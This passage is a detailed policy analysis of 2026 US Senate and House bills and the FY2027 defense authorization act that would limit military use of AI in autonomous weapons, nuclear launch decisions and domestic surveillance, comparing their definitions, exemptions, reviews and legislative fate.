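Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, introduced S. 4682, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on June 4. The bill would require every autonomous weapon and "artificial intelligence capability" to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It contains no specific limits on nuclear weapons or surveillance. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, Democrat of Virginia, had a similar bill in the House.

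Kelly defines that phrase as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the situation in which the weapon operates, to supervise, intervene in or terminate its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. Just Security found that this came closest of all the proposals to defining meaningful human control. It is easier to test than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an inspector can check whether an operator has a way to stop the weapon.

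However, the definition qualifies its language on supervising and stopping a weapon with the words "when appropriate given system design", which appear four times in the bill. If engineers built a drone without a radio link, the Pentagon could argue that supervision was not appropriate for that design. Some qualification is probably necessary, since an ordinary missile without a data link can't be called back after launch, but this one lets designers decide how much control people keep.

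The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's testing office, would have to certify any weapon that could attack without human supervision before the military fielded it. A separate team would first try to jam, deceive and manipulate the weapon. Testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update or change in operating environment. The director does not run weapons programs, so this check is more independent than the Secretary's own certification under Slotkin's waiver. The standard is lower than Slotkin's in one respect, because the weapon would have to meet the Pentagon's usual reliability standards rather than match the record of trained people. The bill's only exception is a narrow one for supervised weapons that intercept incoming threats.

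The main safeguard after deployment in Kelly's bill is a central record of failures, modeled on aviation safety reporting. It would include near misses, such as a drone that selected a bus as a target but did not fire. Operators could report their concerns without fear of reprisal, and the Pentagon would brief Congress on the findings twice a year. The bill would also require operators to keep practicing identifying targets by hand, in case the AI fails.

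Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, joined Kelly on a companion bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, which would have the Pentagon study how AI affects troops' skills. In a statement in *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by Kelly's office, Cotton said that American military advantage would depend on "leveraging AI as much as possible" and on carrying on when it fails. He did not sign on to Kelly's requirements for weapons.

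### Schiff: an accountable commander

Schiff introduced the HALO Act (S. 4697) on June 8. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or attack targets. The Pentagon would have to identify a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements. That officer would be accountable under military and international law, however much the AI contributed, and would have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

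This would stop an officer from blaming the software. But the bill defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. If a platoon launches a drone, that could be a four-star general thousands of miles away. The general could approve a class of attacks in advance but could hardly judge each one. Accountability would mean more if it fell on the officer who knew the circumstances and authorized the mission.

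Schiff's bill would bar an uncrewed weapon that loses communications from attacking any target that an operator has not already selected. The word "supervision" in Slotkin's bill does not settle whether such an attack is allowed. Schiff would also require three senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, much as Directive 3000.09 does. Unlike the directive, his bill requires a review for defensive weapons that would fire over densely populated areas. Tests would have to include a realistic civilian presence.

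Schiff's bill limits nuclear uses of AI more broadly than Slotkin's. It forbids using AI to remove a person from any action "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. This covers warning and advice, though AI may still assist with both.

His surveillance limits are the most detailed of the five. The Pentagon could not use AI to track anyone's location in the United States without an individualized court order or warrant, unless the Constitution or federal law required it. The limits would still apply to data the Pentagon shared with another agency, such as the FBI, which closes a gap in Slotkin's bill. Some of the bans seem too wide. One forbids the use of AI to determine any individual's religion, ethnicity or "political identity", with no exception for foreigners, so military intelligence could not use AI to work out whether a Russian general supported the president.

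Schiff also tries to limit purchases of Americans' personal data. His definition covers anonymized records that someone could link to a person or a device, so removing names from a location file would not exempt it. But the clause is in a list of prohibited uses of AI, so it would not cover an employee who bought a broker's file through an ordinary contract without using AI. The ban on AI location tracking would still restrict what the Pentagon did with the file.

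The exceptions create a more serious problem. According to the U.S. Senate text, they exempt unarmed platforms and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from both the weapons rules and the list of prohibited uses. The surveillance limits might therefore not apply to an unarmed surveillance drone or to software that tracks phones by itself. The exemption could even cover an automated early-warning system. The exemption is probably this broad by accident, since the exceptions resemble the exclusions in Directive 3000.09, which make sense for rules about weapons but not for rules about spying.

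Schiff's bill would apply to weapons already in use. The Pentagon would have about a year after enactment to review them, and the Secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any that did not comply. Yet the same passage calls for a justification of "continued use" while engineers fix the weapon, so it is unclear whether the military would have to stop using it. The bill also requires reports to Congress every six months and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Schiff's office said in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails for Defense Department's Use* (2026) that it had consulted industry extensively, but did not name any companies.

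### Coons and Reed: reviews and exemptions

Coons and Reed had the most influence over the defense budget and the NDAA, as the senior Democrats on defense appropriations and on the Armed Services Committee. They introduced S. 4707, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), on June 8. The bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize" the use of autonomy and AI, with continuous human oversight. In the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards around use* (2026), Coons criticized the government for threatening AI companies that refuse its demands, but the bill does not protect suppliers.

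They mainly rely on a review by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and again before fielding. For the second review, the under secretary would also have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. An approval would last three years. This process would give the under secretary, currently Emil Michael, more power than the directive does, because the directive requires three officials to agree each time. González's complaint about Gillibrand's bill applies even more strongly to this process.

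The bill puts weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail in Level 1, and those that pose a moderate or high risk in Level 2. Other AI is in Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely harm a mission. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a one-page summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, describes this as scaling human oversight to risk. The U.S. Senate text barely does so. It calls the two categories "levels of human judgment" but doesn't state how much judgment either requires, and both go through the same reviews. Level 2 adds only a privacy assessment for AI that is not a weapon.

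Ten categories are exempt from the reviews and the general oversight rules. Most resemble the directive's exemptions and exclusions, including supervised defensive weapons, mines and unarmed platforms. The tenth is new and covers any weapon that people do not continuously monitor, if the Secretary finds after a review that it is "safer and more reliable" for its purpose than supervised alternatives. The Secretary must notify the four congressional defense committees and wait 30 days, and the exemption applies only if none of them objects. The text exempts weapons without continuous human supervision, although Just Security describes the exempt weapons as having it.

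Giving every committee a veto may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overrule an executive decision by a vote of one chamber, because binding action must pass both chambers and go to the president. A committee's objection would probably fail for the same reason. Gillibrand's joint resolution avoids this problem because it would have to meet both requirements.

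Three prohibitions would still apply to the exempt weapons. AI could not decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and autonomous weapons could not use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither prohibition has a waiver. For AI monitoring of people in the United States, the Pentagon would need a warrant based on probable cause of a crime, which is much stricter than Slotkin's "legal basis". But the clause ends with an exception for activities "in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The exception may be meant to preserve foreign-intelligence orders, which do not always require probable cause of a crime. It would also let the Pentagon repeat its argument that buying and analyzing commercial data is already legal.

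The Pentagon would have to monitor each fielded system that the oversight rules cover and test any further changes. It would report to Congress every year until 2037.

### The five bills compared

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Kelly | Schiff | Coons-Reed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons** | Lethal force needs "appropriate" judgment and supervision | General ban, including development | Must allow "ultimate human responsibility" | Commander controls force; no new targets after lost contact | Lethal force needs "appropriate" judgment |
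| **Nuclear** | No AI to execute a launch or detonation | Same, and no AI to select targets | No specific limit | A person in every critical step | No AI decision to launch |
| **Surveillance** | Individualized legal basis | Ban on listed kinds of analysis of U.S. persons | No specific limit | Court order for location tracking; limits on buying data | Warrant, unless other law allows it |
| **Exceptions** | Secretary's waiver for weapons | Some defensive and non-lethal weapons; others by vote of Congress | Supervised interceptors | Broad list, including unarmed platforms | Ten categories, including some unmonitored weapons |
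| **Testing** | 2023 directive; human error rate for a waiver | Realistic tests before deployment | Testing director certifies unsupervised weapons | Realistic tests with civilians present | Realistic tests; reviews last three years |
| **Accountability** | Notice of waivers | Identified decision-makers; company reports | Incident record; regular reports | Designated commander; whistleblower channels | Annual reports |

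The bills would treat an American version of Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that reportedly finds and attacks targets by itself, very differently. Slotkin's bill would permit it if the Pentagon considered the human judgment behind its release appropriate. Gillibrand's would ban it until Congress voted to approve it. Kelly's would leave the decision to the testing director. Schiff's would allow it after two senior reviews, but bar it from choosing new targets once an enemy had jammed its communications link. The Coons-Reed bill would require operators to monitor it and be able to switch it off, unless the Secretary found that it was safer without them and no committee objected.

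### Prohibitions or oversight

Slotkin relies almost entirely on three prohibitions, and Kelly almost entirely on oversight. The other bills combine the two.

The case for a few prohibitions is partly political. Slotkin told NOTUS, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, that the country needed "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits". Just Security called her approach "narrower but potentially less disputed" than the others. A short list is easier for senators of both parties to accept, and officers can understand a flat ban without consulting an office in Washington. Long bills also give drafters more chances to make mistakes, as the exceptions in Schiff's bill show.

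Most military AI does work that nobody wants to ban, such as helping people sort information or choose targets. A rule against autonomous killing does not make this software more accurate, but oversight can cover it. Coons and Reed argue that a strict framework is "not a brake on adoption" but the basis for confident adoption. This is plausible, because commanders have good reason to avoid a weapon that might hit their own troops. Records of failures would also help the Pentagon correct faults that testing missed.

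The drawback of the Coons-Reed bill is that it could be read to require an under secretary to review nearly every AI tool in the Pentagon, which would either delay the tools or turn the review into a formality. Such a requirement would also be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of giving soldiers new models within 30 days of release. On the day Gillibrand introduced her bill, Trump signed an order rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" of AI.

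Just Security also found that Slotkin's was the only bill that did not try to ensure that operators understand their systems. That is slightly harsh, because the 2023 directive her bill cites requires training and understandable controls. But the bill itself has no such requirement, and an operator who doesn't know when a system fails can't supervise it well. Even the longer bills don't specify how much time and information a person needs before approving a strike.

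William Hartung considered Slotkin's bill flawed but said it gave others something to improve, and the same was true of Gillibrand's. Bans and oversight are both needed, because without reports it is hard to check whether the Pentagon is obeying a ban, and a review board can approve anything if nothing is banned. A flat ban suits nuclear launch, where the Pentagon has little to gain from an exception. Targeting software needs continuing oversight because its uses and faults keep changing.

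Some Republican support for limits came later, in the House, where Tom Barrett of Michigan joined the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs on July 17 on a bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons. For the first five years, commanders would also have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). None of the Senate bills has that rule, which directly addresses the problem of people approving a machine's suggestions too readily. The House bill's main requirement is looser, because "or" would let the Pentagon choose general oversight instead of approval for each strike. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) argues that human judgment cannot be reduced to "who clicks last".

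## The annual defense bill, June to December 2026

On June 2, 2026, Slotkin said she expected the limits in her bill to go into the base text of the fiscal year 2027 NDAA, the draft that the Armed Services Committee would amend the following week. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* quotes her as saying, "Base text means there's [bipartisan] agreement." She said a controversial provision would not have got that far.

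She had some reason to be optimistic about Republicans. A few days earlier, Vice President JD Vance had told graduates of the Air Force Academy to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". NOTUS also quoted Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, as saying that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI.

The committee approved its bill on June 10 by 18 votes to 9, with limits on all three of Slotkin's subjects. But according to the Arms Control Association, most of the wording came from the bill that Coons and Reed introduced on June 8, and substantial parts came from Kelly's. The Republican majority accepted the provisions into the base text. The full committee debated the bill in closed session (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026), so outsiders can't see who asked for changes to Slotkin's wording, or why.

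Just Security described the committee's text as banning the same uses of AI as Slotkin's bill, without her waiver. The Arms Control Association considered it less specific on surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. The Arms Control Association's account fits the text better. The text does omit the waiver, but each of its three bans covers something different from Slotkin's.

### The committee's wording and Slotkin's

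Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the text of the committee's bill, S. 4784. Among the bill's main AI provisions, section 1647 would add a section on autonomous weapons and AI to title 10 of the U.S. Code, the main body of law on the armed forces. Section 1653 would order the Secretary of Defense to issue regulations on human responsibility for the use of force.

| | Slotkin's bill | Senate committee's bill |
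|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons** | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision" | No lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| **Nuclear weapons** | No AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" one | No AI or autonomy for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of one |
| **Surveillance** | No AI monitoring of people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis" | No AI monitoring of them, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law" |
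| **Protest, worship and other protected activity** | No AI used solely to monitor it | No separate rule |
| **Directive 3000.09** | The version of January 25, 2023 | The directive "or any successor directive" |
| **Ways around the bans** | Secretary's waiver, for weapons only | No waiver, but another statute can make exceptions |

On weapons, the committee dropped the word "supervision" from the ban. A separate provision would partly replace it by requiring personnel to "consistently monitor" any deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. Unlike the ban, this requirement has exceptions.

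The committee's ban is broader than Slotkin's in another way, because it covers "autonomy" as well as AI. A radar-hunting drone that follows fixed rules might fall outside her limit, but simple software alone would not exempt it from the committee's ban.

The change to the definition of an autonomous weapon is more worrying. The committee uses the directive's definition but excludes any weapon that qualifies "solely because" its terminal guidance acquires and tracks a "target class" that an operator designated before or at launch. Suppose an operator designates "tanks" and fires a missile toward a valley, where it selects one tank from ten vehicles. Under the 2023 directive, naming a general class of targets doesn't count as selecting a target, so the missile would be autonomous. Under the committee's definition it might not be, and the ban on lethal force without human judgment would not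 apply.

Terminal guidance normally means steering in the last part of a weapon's flight. A drone that circles for two hours looking for something to attack does more than that, so it would probably still count as autonomous. Another part of the section also supports a narrow reading of the exclusion, because it makes an exception for weapons that track a target an operator has "individually designated", if the weapon does not have to discriminate among possible targets. The committee would hardly have needed such a careful exception if weapons that hunt a whole class of targets were already outside the definition. Still, Pentagon lawyers could plausibly argue for the broader exclusion, which they could not do under Slotkin's bill.

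### From carrying out a launch to deciding on one

The committee's nuclear clause closes the main gap in Slotkin's but creates a smaller one. Her clause does not clearly cover software that decides to launch and leaves people to carry out the decision. The committee's clause forbids that, and it would also forbid an automatic retaliation system that runs on fixed rules, whether or not the system counts as AI.

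But the committee's clause seems not to apply once a president has decided to launch. If the Pentagon replaced the officers who turn the keys with an AI program, the program would be executing a human decision. Slotkin's bill would clearly prohibit this. Adding a few words to ban AI from "the decision to initiate" and "the execution of" a launch would close both gaps.

It is also unclear what counts as using AI "for" a decision. In ordinary English, a president who consults a program that recommends a nuclear strike is using it for the decision. Read that way, the clause would restrict AI advice as well as AI control, and perhaps even software that summarizes warning data. The Pentagon would more likely read it as a rule against letting AI make the decision. The clause does not mention using AI to select nuclear targets, which Gillibrand wanted to ban.

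### A surveillance limit that permits lawful surveillance

The surveillance clause changed most. The committee removed the Coons-Reed bill's warrant requirement but kept its exception for activities that other law allows.

The committee's clause lists more activities than Slotkin's. Besides monitoring, tracking, profiling and targeting, it mentions the "collection, querying, or analysis" of information about people in the United States. These words could cover an AI system that gathers data, which her bill does not clearly cover. But the clause applies to such work only when it is "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution of the United States", and therefore already illegal with or without AI. It also exempts anything that complies with applicable law.

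Slotkin's bill would prohibit a military intelligence unit from buying the phone location records of 10,000 people at an antiwar march and using AI to name them. Under the committee's text, the exception would apply if the unit's lawyers concluded that buying and analyzing the records was lawful, which they still plausibly could.

This is close to the position the Pentagon took against Anthropic in February, that existing law gave enough protection. The clause would still give Congress a specific provision to ask about in hearings, and if courts later restricted purchases of data, the Pentagon could not use AI on data it had bought in violation of those rulings. But the clause would not add the protection that Amodei said was missing from the law.

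The outcome may also depend on whether Congress uses the NDAA to revive Section 702, the expired law on collecting foreigners' messages. If it does, searches under Section 702 would presumably be "in accordance with applicable provisions of law", so the AI clause would not restrict them.

### Which systems the section covers

A later subsection of section 1647 could weaken the surveillance ban further. It applies "the requirements of this section" to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting, and says that other systems "are not subject to the requirements of this section". On a literal reading, the ban would not cover software that profiles Americans from their phone records, because such software falls into neither category.

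Lawyers could make two good arguments against applying the limit on scope to the surveillance clause. Courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause with almost no effect. The clause is also in a subsection headed "Prohibitions", so it may not be one of the "requirements" that the limit refers to. These arguments might well succeed, but only if a case reached court. The limit is less likely to weaken the nuclear ban, because a system that decided to launch a nuclear weapon would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapon or as AI for lethal targeting. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the prohibitions apply to all AI the Pentagon uses.

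Section 1647 goes further than Slotkin's bill on targeting software such as Maven. It covers AI that supports confirming a target, deciding to attack it, acquiring it, and working out how and when to strike. Bill Sponsor's copy defines acquisition as locating, identifying and tracking a target that is already "designated". It is less clear whether the section covers software that scans images and proposes new targets, the use that has made Maven so fast. The list also joins the four functions with "and", so someone could argue that it covers only tools that support all four, though that would be a strained reading.

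A more troublesome exception exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the rules on human judgment and review. Targeting software could fit that description. The exception probably does not cover it, because the list of exceptions is described as covering only "categories of autonomous weapon systems" and the section expressly includes AI for lethal targeting. But that reading leaves the exception with no clear purpose.

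### The surviving exemptions

The ten remaining exceptions cover supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, non-lethal cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, systems that are not weapons, and weapons that home in on an individual target a person has chosen.

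The committee dropped the Coons-Reed bill's most questionable exemption, which covered weapons that nobody continuously monitors, and the committee veto attached to it.

The ten exceptions lift the general policy, the rules on human judgment and the reviews, but not the three bans. A warship's automatic gun would therefore skip the review but would still need appropriate human judgment when it used lethal force, as it would under the directive. Just Security was right on this point. Slotkin's bill would let the Secretary sign a waiver to use an autonomous weapon without such judgment, but section 1647 would not. The committee seems to have left this out deliberately, because it did include a waiver in section 1654, which lets the Secretary waive biosecurity checks on AI models in writing and for a limited time.

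However, a broad rule of construction near the end of section 1647 bars reading the section as preventing the "lawful use" of military capabilities, or the "rapid development and deployment" of military AI in "a national security crisis", a conflict or a war. The first part is circular, since a use that breaks the section's bans is not lawful. The second part matters more, because the United States was at war with Iran when the committee approved the bill and the condition would have been met from the start.

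The wartime provision, a rule of construction, can reasonably be read to let the Pentagon postpone or shorten reviews when troops urgently need a weapon, while keeping the bans on how it may use the weapon. If the Pentagon read the provision more broadly, it would find it more useful than Slotkin's waiver, because the provision requires no certification or notice to Congress, and nobody has to declare when a crisis begins or ends.

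The same subsection describes the section as "temporary in nature" until the technology matures enough to need less direct oversight. It sets no end date and assigns nobody to decide when the technology has matured enough. Legally, the section would stay in force until Congress repealed it, but officials could cite the "temporary" wording to justify applying it less strictly as AI improves.

### Reviews, tests and reports

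The Pentagon would have to review each covered weapon or targeting system before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The Arms Control Association wrote that this would codify the directive's existing process. That is true of most of the criteria, but, as in the Coons-Reed bill, one person would decide instead of three. That person would be the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or anyone else the Secretary designates, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

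The Pentagon could keep requiring the directive's three signatures as a matter of policy. But the section calls the directive's procedure a "predecessor review process", which suggests the committee expected the new review to replace it. If it does, this check could be weaker than it was under the directive, which the statute was supposed to strengthen.

An approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar" variant. Weapons that the Pentagon approved or exempted under the old procedure would need a new review, though the section gives no deadline. It is doubtful whether Maven would need one, since the directive probably never covered it and so never exempted it.

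The section describes human control in more detail than Slotkin's bill does. Operators should be able to supervise a weapon, stop it, take over when an enemy jams or deceives it, and understand why it acts as it does. The weapon should keep records of how it chose its targets. But all of this applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the first three items also include Kelly's phrase "when appropriate given system design".

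The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported. A cut that size would make it harder for the office to do the added work reliably.

The committee's text would give Congress more information about what the Pentagon is doing than Slotkin's bill would. It requires a yearly report until 2037 and a central record of failures that includes near misses. Operators would have a way to report problems without fear of reprisal. But the text omits Kelly's proposed twice-yearly briefings to Congress on those failures, and the yearly report need only describe how the Pentagon is carrying out the section. Like Slotkin's bill, the section contains no penalties and no right to sue.

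### Human responsibility under section 1653

Section 1653 is broader and vaguer. Within 180 days, the Secretary would have to issue regulations that keep every use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. Decisions to start or stop using force must be "attributable to human commanders and operators". The rule would cover all weapons, with no list of exceptions, but it would not require a person to approve each target. If a commander released a drone to hunt radars for an hour, the Pentagon could attribute whatever the drone hit to that commander.

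The section's most useful rule would require training and exercises to assess automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much, and to test whether commanders and operators can question or override what the software suggests. The Pentagon would have to look for officers who approve one target after another without checking. The section doesn't specify how much time or evidence an officer should have, and people who know they are being evaluated in an exercise may not behave as they would weeks into a war.

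The committee's text would require weapons with autonomous or AI functions to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", whereas Slotkin's bill tied the law to the 2023 version. The new version that Trump ordered on June 5 would therefore apply as soon as it took effect. The committee added a requirement that individuals in the chain of command be able to exercise appropriate human judgment, so a new directive could not simply drop that standard. The Pentagon could tighten or loosen the rest of the directive.

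The bill also shows how much the committee wants the military to use AI. Section 1641 would set up a system for using AI agents "at scale and speed" across the department, and section 1653 itself would order a joint doctrine for warfare that includes "fully autonomous units". Section 1652 would require AI contractors to disclose many details of their products, including safety filters and guardrail settings. Such disclosure might have prevented some of the suspicion between the Pentagon and Anthropic about what Claude would refuse to do. But nothing in the bill's AI sections, 1641 to 1655, would protect a company that declined to sell for "any lawful use".

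### The House bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its own bill, H.R. 8800, by 44 votes to 12 in early June. The Arms Control Association described the bill's AI provisions as less detailed than the Senate's. They would instruct the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons and military AI and to consider many of the same issues, but would leave more to the department's discretion.

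The House bill would have the directive cover AI that recommends or materially influences decisions about the use of force. This is broader than the Senate committee's list of four functions, and it more clearly includes targeting software that proposes new targets. But the Pentagon would write the rules and could change them later. Trump had already ordered an update, so the House bill would mostly affect its contents.

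On July 17, Representative Tom Barrett, Republican of Michigan, and two Democrats introduced a bill with stricter rules, but the committee had already finished its work. The full House took up H.R. 8800 on July 21, with 320 amendments eligible for debate. Barrett's rule on checking AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI would complement section 1653 well, because an officer can question software's output more effectively with independent evidence to compare it with.

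### Votes on the floor

The NDAA usually attracts large majorities from both parties. In 2026 it ran into trouble in both chambers, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

House leaders first tried to bring their bill to the floor on June 30, but the House rejected the terms of debate by 224 votes to 198. On July 21, it accepted a second set of terms by 214 to 211. These terms attached the SAVE America Act, which would impose stricter voter identification rules, to the defense bill before it went to the Senate. The House passed the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212.

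Most Democrats voted against the bill because of the Iran war. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that supporting anything in defense meant "de facto supporting this war with no end in sight" (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, acknowledged that some members disliked parts of the bill but called the vote "just a single step in a long process" (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026).

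The Senate had already stalled on S. 4784. On July 14 its leaders tried to end debate on whether to take up the bill but got only 50 of the 60 votes they needed, with 46 against and four senators absent, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reported that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said his party would not treat the bill as "business as usual" while Trump continued the war without authorization from Congress and without giving enough information about its cost and aims.

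John Thune, the Republican leader, kept open the possibility of another vote. LegiScan's *US SB4784*, an online record of the bill's history, has a July 27 entry for a motion to take up the bill but lists no second roll call. Legis1 found no further progress toward floor debate by September 1.

This is awkward for supporters of the AI limits, because several Democrats wrote the limits and their party blocked the bill containing them. The party may have had good reasons, since a war matters more than most provisions of a defense bill. But the fate of the limits depends partly on disputes about Iran and voter identification, which the sponsors can't resolve by improving the wording.

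### The bill in the fall

The defense bill also attracted other disputes about AI. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported on an attempt to use the bill to shield some AI activity from antitrust law. In November, Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, urged Congress in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) to leave out measures that he thought would harm the AI chip industry. He was concerned with export controls, not weapons or surveillance. Still, if the negotiators decided to save time by removing everything contentious about AI, they might remove the military limits too.

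In October, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pressed for the opposite. Its *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for "robust guardrails" in the bill, so that the Pentagon would uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations as it develops military AI. The Senate text would provide some protection for safety and ethics, but on surveillance it mostly repeats legal obligations the Pentagon already has.

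On October 15, the House-passed bill and the Senate committee's bill were still the versions available for comparison, according to the title and summary of *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On November 12, Democrats were still trying to remove a provision on weapons technology cooperation with Israel, according to *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026). The bill remained unfinished on November 17, when Tiahrt's column appeared.

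As of early December, no compromise text or final vote appears to be public. The House has passed its AI provisions, but only a committee has approved the bill containing the Senate's, so neither set binds the Pentagon.

The Senate doesn't have to pass its own version first, because negotiators can work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. The negotiators would almost certainly have to deal with the voter identification measure. Lee reported that Senate Republican leaders did not have the votes to pass it, and Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until it reached him. If he kept to that, he could veto a defense bill that lacked the measure or let the bill become law unsigned.

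The nuclear ban has the best chance of surviving negotiations, because the Pentagon has long promised to keep people in control of nuclear launches and would give up very little. The Senate's weapons and surveillance bans are also close to what the department already accepts. Negotiators who wanted to defer to the Pentagon would have more reason to cut the reviews, because the reviews could slow its plans to field new models within weeks. Cutting them would leave three short bans, as in Slotkin's bill, but with weaker wording on surveillance and no fixed version of the directive.

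### The end of the 119th Congress

Little time remains, but late passage would not be unusual. Since fiscal year 1977, Congress has enacted the defense bill an average of 45 days after the fiscal year began on October 1, or around mid-November, according to the Congressional Research Service. Presidents vetoed the bills for six of those fiscal years, but Congress still enacted a defense act each time. Most recently, Congress overrode Trump's veto on January 1, 2021, two days before its term ended.

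The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the defense bill has not become law by then, S. 4784 and H.R. 8800 lapse, along with Slotkin's S. 4113 and the other Senate bills on military AI. The Pentagon would continue to follow whatever version of its own directive on autonomous weapons was then in force.

S. 4113 is a separate bill that no committee has reported, so it would lapse even if the NDAA passed with all of the Senate's AI provisions. Slotkin won a six-year term in 2024, so she can reintroduce it in the new Congress.

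The November elections improved her prospects somewhat. *The GOP's national security lame-duck priorities* (Brest, 2026) said on November 16 that Republicans had only weeks to pass their priorities before an "incoming Democrat majority" took over. A majority chooses the committee chairs in its chamber, controls most hearings and subpoenas, and has the most influence over the base text of the next NDAA. Democrats could use those powers to question Pentagon officials about AI surveillance even before passing a law. To enact stricter limits, they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

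If the defense bill fails, Slotkin could offer her three limits again, with fixes drawn from the competing bills. If it passes with section 1647 intact, a short amendment would do more than a new bill. The amendment could restore the requirement of an "individualized, articulable legal basis" for surveillance, extend the nuclear ban to carrying out a launch, and make clear that the bans apply to software that is not part of a weapon.
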